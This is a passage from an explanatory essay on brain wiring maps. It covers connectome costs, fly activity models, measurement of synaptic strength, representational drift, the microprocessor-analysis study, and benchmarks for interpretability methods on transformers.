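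Reconstruction now takes much less money and labour. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. For the fly, human labour fell from 11 hours per neuron in 2018 to under half an hour. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $6 to $7.5 billion, but this estimate is optimistic because mouse neurons are much larger than those of larval zebrafish. The 18.9-millimetre axon is about 19 times as long as a larval zebrafish's entire brain.

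Expansion microscopy might reduce the cost further. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells and spreads the tissue's parts apart, so a light microscope can separate details that were too close together. A method called LICONN expanded tissue 16-fold and resolved about 20 nanometres, enough to trace every neuron in the sample. It imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 300 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 1,100 for one of the electron microscopes that MICrONS used. A faster system imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but far too coarsely to trace every neuron. Expansion also lets researchers label particular proteins, which would supply some of the molecular information that electron microscopy lacks.

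Molecular barcodes are meant to reduce the need for proofreading. The research organisation E11 Bio used viruses to make each neuron produce a combination of up to 18 marker proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. A mouse brain has more neurons than that, so some must share a combination, but two nearby fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if they are hundreds of micrometres apart. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

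The most advanced mouse projects cover much less than a whole brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a $150 million programme, originally planned to run until 2028. It includes two attempts to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a little over 2% of the whole. Harvard leads one, in the hippocampus. That project seems to have been affected by changes to NIH funding in early 2025, though the work appears to be continuing without that money. The Allen Institute leads the other, and plans to use two electron microscopes with 91 beams each.

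Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 such microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in five years. Scaling up from two microscopes for 10 cubic millimetres gives 84 to 92, about twice their estimate. An essay in The Transmitter, *To develop better nervous-system visualizations, we need to think BIG*, predicts a full mouse connectome within a decade or two. That seems possible, since the obstacles are money and labour rather than physical limits.

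Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist and a leader in this kind of mapping, does not expect the finished map to explain the brain. Around 2020 he told Nautilus that someone with all the data about New York City still could not claim to understand it, because too much happens there at once. He thought describing the brain was a more realistic aim, and that anyone who wanted to relate neurons to behaviour would still need the wiring diagram.

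### Predicting a fly's activity from its wiring

Two 2024 models of the fruit fly are the best evidence that wiring reveals a good deal about activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe both in their survey, which Philip Shiu, who led the work on one of the models, co-wrote.

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. Because the same small circuit repeats from column to column, they could extend a detailed reconstruction of a small region across 721 columns. They took the number of synapses from the anatomy and the signs of the connections from gene expression. They could not determine from the anatomy each cell type's response speed and resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between one type and another. They found these values by training the model, like any artificial network, to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film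 clips.

The team did not train the model on recordings from neurons, yet its simulated cells came to behave like real ones. Some responded to light and others to dark, and the cell types T4 and T5 preferred movement in particular directions, as they do in living flies. The result depended heavily on using the correct connections and signs, but also on knowing the task. Decades of experiments had shown that this circuit detects motion, and the team built that knowledge into the training. Nobody could specify the task nearly so well for most of the mouse cortex.

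Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons, nearly the whole brain, and fitted only one number. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, leaks back towards its resting voltage, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The weight of the connection from A to B is

weight = W × (number of synapses from A to B) × (+1 if A excites, −1 if A inhibits)

where W is the same for every connection in the brain. If an excitatory neuron with 20 synapses onto B and an inhibitory one with 15 fire together, B's input is 5W. The team set W so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for feeding to about 80% of its maximum.

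They then simulated feeding and antennal grooming, and compared the results with experiments in which they imaged, silenced or activated neurons in real flies. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the percentage is less informative unless we know how many predictions a simpler rule would also have got right. The team had also calibrated W on feeding, one of the two behaviours tested. The simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas real brains are always active, and the model leaves out gap junctions and most effects of neuromodulators.

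A similar method failed to predict the sizes of responses in the worm. The difference may be partly due to the worm's heavy reliance on signals outside its synapses. But many of the fly tests were also easier. Some tested whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour, for example, which a model can predict correctly while getting the size of every response wrong.

Another difficulty is that a cell type in the mouse cortex includes a huge number of neurons that respond best to different stimuli. In the fly, a cell type often consists of a few neurons that do much the same job in every animal, so researchers can combine one fly's wiring with another's activity. For the mouse cortex, Bae and colleagues conclude that wiring rules based on cell type alone will not be enough, and that researchers need activity and wiring from the same mouse.

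### One wiring diagram, many possible activities

Even a perfect map with every weight on it can leave the activity undecided. Suppose that two neurons excite each other with a known weight of 0.5:

A(t + 1) = g × 0.5 × B(t)

B(t + 1) = g × 0.5 × A(t)

The gain, g, is how strongly each neuron responds to its input. It depends on the cell's ion channels, which the map does not show. The same wiring can therefore produce different activity after a brief input that excites both neurons equally. If g is 1, the activity halves at every step. If g is 2, it continues indefinitely and the pair acts as a memory. If g is 2.2, it grows by 10% per step.

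Recording just one of the neurons is enough to determine g. If A's activity halves at each step, g must be 1, and the observer can work out B's activity without recording it. Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this effect in larger simulated networks. They gave a "student" network the wiring of a "teacher" but not the properties of its individual neurons, and trained it on the teacher's task. The student could learn the task and still produce activity quite different from the teacher's. When they also fitted the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its remaining neurons came to match the teacher's too.

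The number of recordings needed depends on dimensionality, so a network of a million neurons whose activity has 20 dimensions should need roughly as many as a network of a thousand neurons with the same dimensionality, which is encouraging for large brains. But in the mouse cortex, new dimensions were still appearing at a million neurons, so a modest sample might be enough to predict the main patterns of activity and still miss the many small ones.

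The theory also assumes that the wiring diagram is complete. MICrONS has recordings from tens of thousands of neurons, which may be plenty, but its map stops at the edges of the block. Many of the axons inside belong to neurons elsewhere in the brain, and the project didn't record those neurons' activity or map the connections that drive them.

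## Synapses in living animals: measuring strengths that keep changing

The MICrONS map shows the locations and approximate sizes of one mouse's synapses a week after the last recording of its activity. To know the synapses' strengths while the network was running, someone would have to measure them in the living animal and finish before they had changed much.

### What a weight consists of

A chemical synapse releases its transmitter in packets. The simplest description of its strength has three parts:

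average response = n × p × q

Here n is the number of sites that can release a packet, p is the *release probability* (the chance that a site releases its packet when a spike arrives), and q is the receiving cell's response to one packet, which depends on how many receptors the cell has at that site.

Two synapses with the same average response can behave differently. Suppose both have two release sites, each of which releases a packet of transmitter with probability p, and each packet produces a response of size q. Synapse A has p = 0.25 and q = 0.6 millivolts, and synapse B has p = 0.75 and q = 0.2 millivolts, so both average 0.3 millivolts per spike. But A gives no response to 56% of spikes, and B to only 6%. If a second spike arrives before either synapse has replaced the packets it used, A's average response falls to 0.225 millivolts and B's to 0.075. A model that stores only the average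 strength of each synapse would not capture these differences.

A synapse's effect also depends on its position, because a signal weakens as it travels along the dendrite to the cell body. Neighbouring synapses that are active together may produce less than the sum of their separate effects, so the effect of one depends on whether the others are active. One neuron often has several synapses onto another, and most electrical methods measure only their combined effect.

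*Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) describes release probability as critical to a synapse's strength but difficult to measure directly at a single synapse. Release probability may also account for much of the variation in strength between connections. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes earlier recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex, in which the responses varied 20-fold. Neither the number of synapses nor their position on the dendrite explained much of this variation, and simulations suggested that release probability was the main cause.

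### Electrodes, synapse size and tagged receptors

The most direct way to measure a connection is to put an electrode in each of two neurons, make one fire and record the other's response. If the connection is direct, the response usually begins within five milliseconds. The response is typically about a millivolt or less, so experimenters average many repetitions, and it is hard to keep several electrodes in place for that long. *High-throughput in vivo synaptic connectivity mapping of neuronal micro-circuits* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most neurons anyone had tested together this way was 12 in a slice of tissue and four in a living brain. Counting each direction separately, 12 neurons have 132 possible connections and four have 12.

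Electron microscopy could be used to estimate the strengths of far more synapses, if size is a good guide to strength. Holler and colleagues tested this in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). They recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged every suspected contact between them. Strength rose linearly with size, which supports estimating weights from a map such as MICrONS, which contains 524 million synapses. The synapses also had at least 2.7 release sites on average, more than the one per synapse assumed under an influential hypothesis. But size can only be used to estimate the average response, and two synapses of the same size could still differ as A and B do.

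Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, studied how precisely the brain sets the size of a synapse. They looked for axons in the rat hippocampus that formed two or more synapses on the same dendrite. These synapses share the same history of activity on both sides, so they should be the same size if that history determines it. They sat on spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses are found, and the spine heads were nearly identical in size. From the small differences, the team calculated that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

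*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), which used a larger map of mouse visual cortex, describes synapse size as the sum of a two-valued part and a graded part. When two synapses joined the same two neurons, their two-valued parts were strongly correlated, but their graded parts were not. The graded part may therefore be largely spontaneous fluctuation. If so, the exact size of a synapse at death reveals little more about what the animal had learned than whether the synapse was in its large or small state.

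Neither approach can follow the same synapses over time, but imaging tagged receptors can. In *Visualizing synaptic plasticity in vivo by large-scale imaging of endogenous AMPA receptors* (2021), Graves, Roth and colleagues bred mice with a fluorescent tag on their AMPA receptors, which produce most of the fast response at excitatory synapses. This let them image hundreds of thousands of synapses in behaving mice. *Cross-modality supervised image restoration enables nanoscale tracking of synaptic plasticity* (2023) uses mice whose tag glows strongly only when the receptor is on the cell's surface, where transmitter can reach it. The tag makes nearly all the excitatory synapses in the cortex visible.

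Hundreds of thousands of synapses are still less than 0.2% of those in the MICrONS block. A synapse's brightness reflects only its receptors, so it is a guide to q but not to p, and it does not show which axon is on the other side. Tagging can also change how much of the receptor a cell makes, according to *The Shaping of AMPA Receptor Surface Distribution by Neuronal Activity* (2022).

### Stimulating neurons with light

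In a 2023 preprint, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in October 2025, Chen and colleagues replaced all but one electrode with light in experiments on anaesthetised mice. They used a virus to make some neurons in the visual cortex produce a light-sensitive protein, then attached the electrode to a neuron without the protein. They used a hologram to shape a laser into a spot 12 micrometres wide and fired the surrounding neurons with it one at a time, ten a second. At that rate, stimulating 100 neurons 30 times each takes five minutes.

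The team tested 549 candidates around 12 target neurons and found 41 connections. Nearly all came from within 200 micrometres of the target. The average response was 5 picoamperes, not far above the recording noise of 2 to 3, and a connected neuron produced a detectable response on about 70% of trials. The laser also had an estimated 6.4% probability of firing a neighbour of the intended neuron.

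More than nine in ten of these tests found no connection, so it should be quicker to test neurons in groups. Suppose exactly one of seven neurons is connected to the target. An experimenter can find it in three tests instead of seven by stimulating neurons 1, 3, 5 and 7 together, then 2, 3, 6 and 7, then 4, 5, 6 and 7. If only the first and third groups produce a response, the connected neuron must be number 5.

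With several connections of different strengths, the calculation is harder. Chen and colleagues used *compressed sensing*, which looks for the list of strengths x that minimises

½ × ‖y − Ax‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of x)

where y is the list of measured responses and A is a table of which neurons each light pattern stimulated. The first term penalises strengths that fail to match the measurements. The second penalises large totals and so favours solutions with few connections, and λ sets the balance between the two.

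The method assumes that inputs add up, but they did only roughly. Across all the experiments, the response to a group rose by only about half as much as the sum of its members' separate responses. Using a third of the measurements that one-by-one testing needs, the method found about 60% of the connections, with false positives averaging just under 40%. Chen and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy limited, but their measure of accuracy also counts correctly identified non-connections. A method that reported no connections would be correct for 92% of the candidates.

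Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, improved the calculation and tested it on about 12,000 candidate neurons in brain slices. Light sometimes fails to fire a neuron, and ordinary compressed sensing counts these failures as evidence of weak connections. Their model therefore estimates which neurons fired on each trial. A separate artificial network disentangles overlapping responses, so they could stimulate groups of ten neurons 30 times a second. They needed less than 0.2 seconds of stimulation per candidate, compared with 1.1 seconds for an existing method that tests neurons one at a time.

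The strengths estimated from groups agreed well with those from single neurons for connections from one type of inhibitory neuron to pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons (an average R² of 0.89). For connections between pyramidal cells, the two approaches mostly identified the same connections but agreed much less on their strengths (an average R² of 0.39). Triplett and colleagues say that the method needs further validation in living brains, because they have more spontaneous activity and more indirect effects than slices.

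Both teams still had to attach an electrode to every target neuron. Chen's colleagues in Paris hope to replace these electrodes with fluorescent indicators, according to Institut de la Vision's *Mapping synapses in real-time* (2026). Voltage imaging is one candidate. *Optical Recordings of Unitary Synaptic Connections Reveal High and Random Local Connectivity* (2025) used it to test many connections at once in slices, but detected only the larger responses. In *All-optical voltage interrogation for probing synaptic plasticity in vivo*, Carolan, Land and colleagues (2025) used a light-only approach in living animals.

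Missing the weak connections matters because they may help determine what a neuron responds to. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* (2023) cites a study of ferrets in which a neuron's preferences depended on the total weight of all the synapses active together and could not be predicted from the strong ones alone. In mouse visual cortex, however, the strongest connections tend to link neurons with similar preferences.

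The newest microscopes extend the reach of light stimulation but not its precision. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) stimulated chosen neurons in one or more areas of the mouse cortex and recorded the effects in others. Like the responses in the worm atlas, these effects can travel through many pathways, so they do not measure the strength of any one synapse.

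### Inferring connections from spikes

Researchers can also look for connections without stimulating any neurons. If neuron A excites neuron B, B should fire unusually often in the few milliseconds after A's spikes. *Engineers record neurons to pinpoint synaptic links* (Boyd, 2022) reports that a Rice University team used this pattern, recorded with 1,024 electrodes, to map "up to 1 million potential synaptic links" in a living brain.

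The word "potential" matters because the million is probably the number of neuron pairs the team could test, not the number of synapses it found. The implant appears to be the one that, according to *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes*, isolated 987 neurons in a cubic millimetre. These form 987 × 986 = 973,182 pairs if each direction counts separately. Boyd also mentions tens of thousands of neurons, which is hard to reconcile with 987.

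Testing a pair of neurons for a connection takes many spikes. Suppose that A and B each fire five times a second, and that the synapse makes B fire an extra spike after one in 200 of A's. In any two-millisecond window, B has a 1% chance of firing anyway. After N spikes from A, the synapse has added 0.005N coincidences to a chance total of about 0.01N, which varies by about 0.1√N. For the excess to be five times this variation, N must be 10,000, which takes 33 minutes. An excess of three times would take only 12 minutes, but among 973,182 pairs it would produce about 1,300 false connections. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds is almost impossible to test this way, since the synapse would add only about two coincidences an hour.

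Longer recordings solve this problem but not the problem of common input. If a third neuron, C, excites A after one millisecond and B after three, B will tend to fire two milliseconds after A even if no synapse connects them. The usual remedy is to record C as well and fit all the connections at once, so that C's influence accounts for the correlation.

Das and Fiete, in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, showed that this remedy can fail even with large amounts of data from every neuron in the circuit. The cause is a mismatch between how the circuit works and what the fitted model assumes. For example, suppose that C varies at random and drives both of the others:

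A(t) = C(t − 1)

B(t) = C(t − 2)

An observer who assumes that every signal takes one step tries to predict B(t) from A(t − 1) and C(t − 1). Since A(t − 1) equals C(t − 2), A predicts B perfectly and C appears to contribute nothing. The observer therefore reports a connection from A to B that doesn't exist and misses the real one from C, no matter how long the recording is.

Some mismatch is inevitable with real neurons. It does the most harm in strongly recurrent circuits, where signals travel round loops and keep many unconnected neurons closely correlated. Such circuits may be common; according to a seminar abstract on World Wide, macaque motor cortex operates in a strongly recurrent regime.

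As in the worm, perturbation can help, because making A fire at random would expose the false connection. Das and Fiete suggest injecting strong noise into the network or pushing it far from its usual state. The Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) adds that a simple suppressive input might be enough, which would be much easier than controlling every neuron separately. Fitting the worm model to responses to stimulation helped protect it against such errors, as did the connectome, which ruled out most possible connections in advance.

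### How quickly synapses change

The fastest changes can happen during the measurement. A synapse that has just fired may be weaker because it has used up packets, or stronger because calcium left over from the last spike raises its release probability. This *short-term plasticity* lasts from milliseconds to seconds. To avoid it, Chen and colleagues preferred to stimulate each neuron less than once a second, but in nine of their 12 experiments they used bursts of six pulses at ten pulses a second.

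Learning can change synapses within minutes. In *long-term potentiation*, strong activity on both sides of a synapse strengthens it for hours or longer and enlarges its spine. *Linking spontaneous and stimulated spine dynamics* (2023) confirms an earlier finding that mainly small spines grow, which suggests that new memories may form at small synapses while large ones hold older memories.

Whole spines appear and disappear over days, but estimates of how many do so vary widely. *Long-term in vivo imaging of experience-dependent synaptic plasticity in adult cortex* (Trachtenberg et al., 2002) reported that about half of the spines followed in mice lasted at least a month, while the rest lasted a few days or less. *Long-term dendritic spine stability in the adult cortex* (Grutzendler, Kasthuri and Gan, 2002) reported that 96% lasted a month. The teams studied different cortical areas in mice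 of different ages and opened the skull in different ways, and the surgery may increase turnover. The MICrONS mouse would have lost only about 1% of its spines in the week between the last recording and its death if the lower turnover rate is right, but it could have lost a large share at the higher rate.

Dendritic spines seem to turn over faster in the hippocampus. *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus* (Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer, 2015) estimated that they last one to two weeks on average.

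Unlike the weights of a trained language model, synapses keep changing even when the animal is learning nothing new. Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein (2017) review the evidence in *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections* and call it a challenge to the theory that memories are stored as lasting patterns of synaptic strength. According to *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, larger synapses tend to survive longer than small ones, whatever their activity. But their sizes still fluctuate. Some theorists now propose that memories are stored in the pattern of connections across a network rather than in individual synapses.

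### Measuring a cubic millimetre

Suppose that an instrument could measure any synapse in one second. The MICrONS block, which is slightly smaller than a cubic millimetre, has an estimated 565 million once the software's count of 524 million is corrected for errors. Measuring them one at a time would take 18 years, several times as long as a mouse lives. Meanwhile some of the synapses already measured would disappear. If a fraction r disappears per unit of time and the whole job takes time T, the share of measured synapses that still exist at the end is

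(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The table shows the share that would be gone at two rates of turnover. One is the 4% monthly loss that Grutzendler and colleagues found in the cortex. The other is based on an average lifetime of ten and a half days, the middle of the range for the hippocampus.

| Synapses measured at once | Time needed | Gone by the end, slow turnover | Gone by the end, fast turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
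| 1 | 18 years | 89% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 65 days | 4% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 16 hours | 0.04% | 3% |

These percentages cover only the synapses that vanish. The finished table would also lack newly formed synapses, and many of the surviving ones would have changed in strength. Even the 16-hour version could not capture changes that take minutes. Even without the heat limit of about 0.1 picowatts per synapse, no existing method can measure the full weights of 10,000 synapses at once.

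The time needed for light stimulation has to be calculated differently, because experimenters test pairs of neurons without knowing in advance which are connected. With 92,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre, each has about 3,100 others within 200 micrometres, ignoring the edges, which makes about 284 million pairs to test. At three seconds per pair, the speed of Chen and colleagues' fastest experiments, this would take 27 years. At Triplett and colleagues' 0.2 seconds, it would take 1.8 years, plus the time needed to attach an electrode to each of the 92,000 neurons in turn. Connections between neurons more than 200 micrometres apart would still be missing.

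### Representational drift

One might expect changes in synapses to alter what neurons respond to. In *representational drift*, the set of neurons that respond to a stimulus, place or action gradually changes, even though the animal's situation and behaviour seem the same.

In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv and colleagues (2013) filmed neurons in mice that repeatedly explored a familiar place. A different set of neurons represented the place each day. The sets from any two days overlapped by only 15 to 25%, but this was enough to work out the mouse's position weeks later. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) found a more complete change in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*. A simple classifier they trained to identify smells from the activity of neurons in mice did little better than guessing 32 days later.

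Some apparent drift may come from small changes in behaviour. *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats* (Liberti et al., 2022) recorded bats that flew almost the same routes day after day. Most neurons kept their preferred locations for weeks, and differences in the flights accounted for most of the apparent changes. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) reanalysed recordings from mouse visual cortex that others had used as evidence of drift. Changes in the animals' behavioural state, such as how alert they were, contributed significantly to it. Tracking errors can also look like drift, since an experimenter who loses a neuron and picks up its neighbour will see a change in responses. These effects probably explain some of the apparent drift but not all of it, and they may matter more in some brain areas than in others.

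Drift in single neurons or synapses does not necessarily change what the network computes. If two inputs to a neuron are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects its output, so the individual weights can drift freely as long as their sum stays the same. An explanation based on the individual weights would then be out of date, but one based only on their sum would still be correct as long as the inputs remained equal.

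## A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a computer chip. They wanted to see what happens when researchers can't blame missing data for a failure, as they can with the nervous system of a worm, a fish or a mouse. They could record the whole chip, repeat any experiment exactly and check the results against a design that engineers already understood.

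### The chip and its three games

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project, Visual6502, had dissolved the casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the circuits, partly with software and partly by hand. The resulting wiring diagram has 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches. A transistor's inputs determine its output, so the diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

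Jonas and Kording used three games in place of an animal's behaviour: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each without a player, because the simulation was too slow to play and had no joystick.

Engineering students learn the chip's design in layers. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The chip does this with an adder made of one-bit adders, which turn 1 + 1, for example, into a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. Each one-bit adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the analyses would lead towards a description like this.

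### What the analyses returned

They started with the wiring, using an algorithm designed for connectomes to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by how they were connected. One type stored the chip's state between ticks of its clock. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. These groups reflect real patterns in the design, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nothing in the groups suggests that the chip executes instructions.

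Jonas and Kording then performed the equivalent of brain lesions. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor belongs to some general-purpose part, such as an adder, and a game presumably fails if it needs that part while starting up. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the third row that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

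Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The rates of a few transistors varied closely with brightness, but none of the five they present has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The correlation probably arose because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

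Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were barely correlated, but the number that switched on together differed from what would be expected if they were independent. Weak correlations can have this effect because they add up. If every pair among 64 units has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of their total activity is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be for independent units. Recordings from brains show both patterns, and neuroscientists have used them to draw conclusions about how neurons interact.

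Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over regions of the chip to imitate local field potentials, the combined electrical signals of many neurons near an electrode. The averages oscillated at different frequencies in different regions and looked much like brain recordings. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation.

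They used the same regional averages to test *Granger causality*, a common way of inferring which brain regions influence which. It compares two predictions of region Y's activity:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t − 1) + a₂Y(t − 2) + … + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t − 1) + a₂Y(t − 2) + … + b₁X(t − 1) + b₂X(t − 2) + … + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves the prediction of Y. The version used here also accounts for the other regions. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

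The last analysis was the only one to use all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table X of every transistor's activity over time as a product of two much smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers. It does this by minimising

‖X − WH‖²

One of the six components rose and fell with the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third tracked the switch between reading and writing memory. These signals are important to how the chip works, so this was the most successful analysis. However, Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the components with a list of 25 signals they already knew, and nobody has such a list for a brain. Knowing that the chip has a clock also doesn't explain what the chip does at each tick.

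### Whether the failure carries over to brains

Jonas and Kording argue that if these methods cannot explain a simple processor, we should not expect them to explain a brain, however much data we collect. The chip is enough to show that a tuned unit, a regional rhythm or a selective lesion effect can appear in a system without meaning what neuroscientists usually take it to mean. But we cannot infer from one chip how often the same mistake happens in studies of brains.

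The most obvious objection is that the chip is too different from a brain. A small team designed it, it carries out instructions one after another, and disabling any one of 1,946 transistors (55% of the total) stops at least one game. Few single neurons matter that much in a mammal, although some do in worms and flies. Forcing a transistor on may also be more disruptive than removing it, because the transistor can keep sending a wrong signal to the rest of the circuit. Michael Lewicki, a computational neuroscientist, told Communications of the ACM that a few researchers' failure to work out a processor is weak evidence about a field that has spent decades developing specialised tools for the brain. He agreed, though, that data are necessary but not sufficient.

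Jonas and Kording accept that we should be careful about generalising from processors to brains, but they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of component, no randomness and clearly separate modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that engineers might accept a module-by-module description of the chip, but that we don't know what the brain's modules are or whether it has that kind of hierarchy. So the differences probably weaken the lesion result in particular, but they don't give us a reason to trust the other methods more when they are applied to brains.

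The choice of games is a more serious weakness. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ because of the programs on their cartridges, which are outside the processor, so asking which transistors are responsible for Donkey Kong was a bad question from the start. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the lesions could have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but they reply that neuroscientists can rarely make an animal use only one of its brain's functions.

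The simulation also allowed better experiments, because researchers could change any combination of transistors. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested what changing combinations of elements reveals beyond changing them one at a time. They used a small network that they had evolved to play Space Invaders, which scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Silencing its neurons one at a time suggested that neuron 0 hardly mattered, but when they cut single connections, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage.

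They then silenced neurons in many combinations and calculated each one's *Shapley value*, which is the average change in score when that neuron is added back to a partly silenced network, taken over different orders of restoring the neurons. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough for a score of 100. Silencing only one changes nothing, so single lesions give both a value of zero. But when both are silenced and then restored in turn, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50. Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure.

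Combined lesions would probably have improved the chip study as well, though even testing every pair of transistors would take about 6.2 million experiments. The results would still only rank parts by importance and would not explain how an adder works.

Jonas and Kording say that the most obvious help would have been a better theory. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also argues that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and it extends the lesson to language models. Research on the fruit fly's sense of direction had such a theory, the *ring attractor*, in which neurons form a ring and the position of an active patch on the ring represents the direction the animal is facing. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues,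 2021) describes how recordings had already identified neurons that track the fly's heading. The connectome then helped researchers work out how the circuit converts directions relative to the fly's body into directions relative to the world.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with a fly heading circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons. It simplifies the wiring to its effective structure, then searches for synaptic weights that make the circuit work as a ring attractor. This shows that the wiring could work this way, but not that the fly uses those weights.

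### Artificial networks with known algorithms

Trained artificial networks are more like brains than a processor is, and experimenters can record and alter them just as freely. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using them to test neuroscientists' methods. For example, an analysis of a network that reads noisy handwritten digits might separate the patterns of activity that represent the digit from those that represent the noise. If the separation is correct, deleting the noise patterns should make the network more accurate, and the method passes the test only if it does.

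Lindsay prefers networks whose algorithm nobody knows in advance, because people who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. In the chip study, for example, Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. But without a known answer, a tester cannot tell what a method has missed, so other researchers have built networks around algorithms they chose themselves.

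One tool for this is Tracr, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes. Tracr compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, with the attention and feedforward parts described earlier. It computes the weights directly instead of training them. One such program reports the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, so the input "x a c x" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The review warns that findings on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, which look very different. Most of the weights in a compiled model, for example, are zero.

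In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to follow known algorithms. Suppose a program first computes s = a + b and then outputs s × c. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the output is 9. On another input, with a = 4 and b = 1, s is 5. If the part of the network assigned to s does compute it, copying that part's activations from the second run into the first should change the output to 5 × 3 = 15. The training rewards the network for giving the correct output after such swaps. It also penalises any change in output after a swap in a part that should play no role, so that the network cannot use those parts to compute the answer.

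Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to test five methods for finding a *circuit*, the set of parts and connections that carries out a task. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The best-known method, ACDC, tests connections by removing them one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. It clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison of the two, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, was inconclusive. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effect of each change from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to very small changes. Its basic form did poorly, but a version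 that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC. No method was best on every model, and in one case ACDC did worse than all the others except basic attribution patching.

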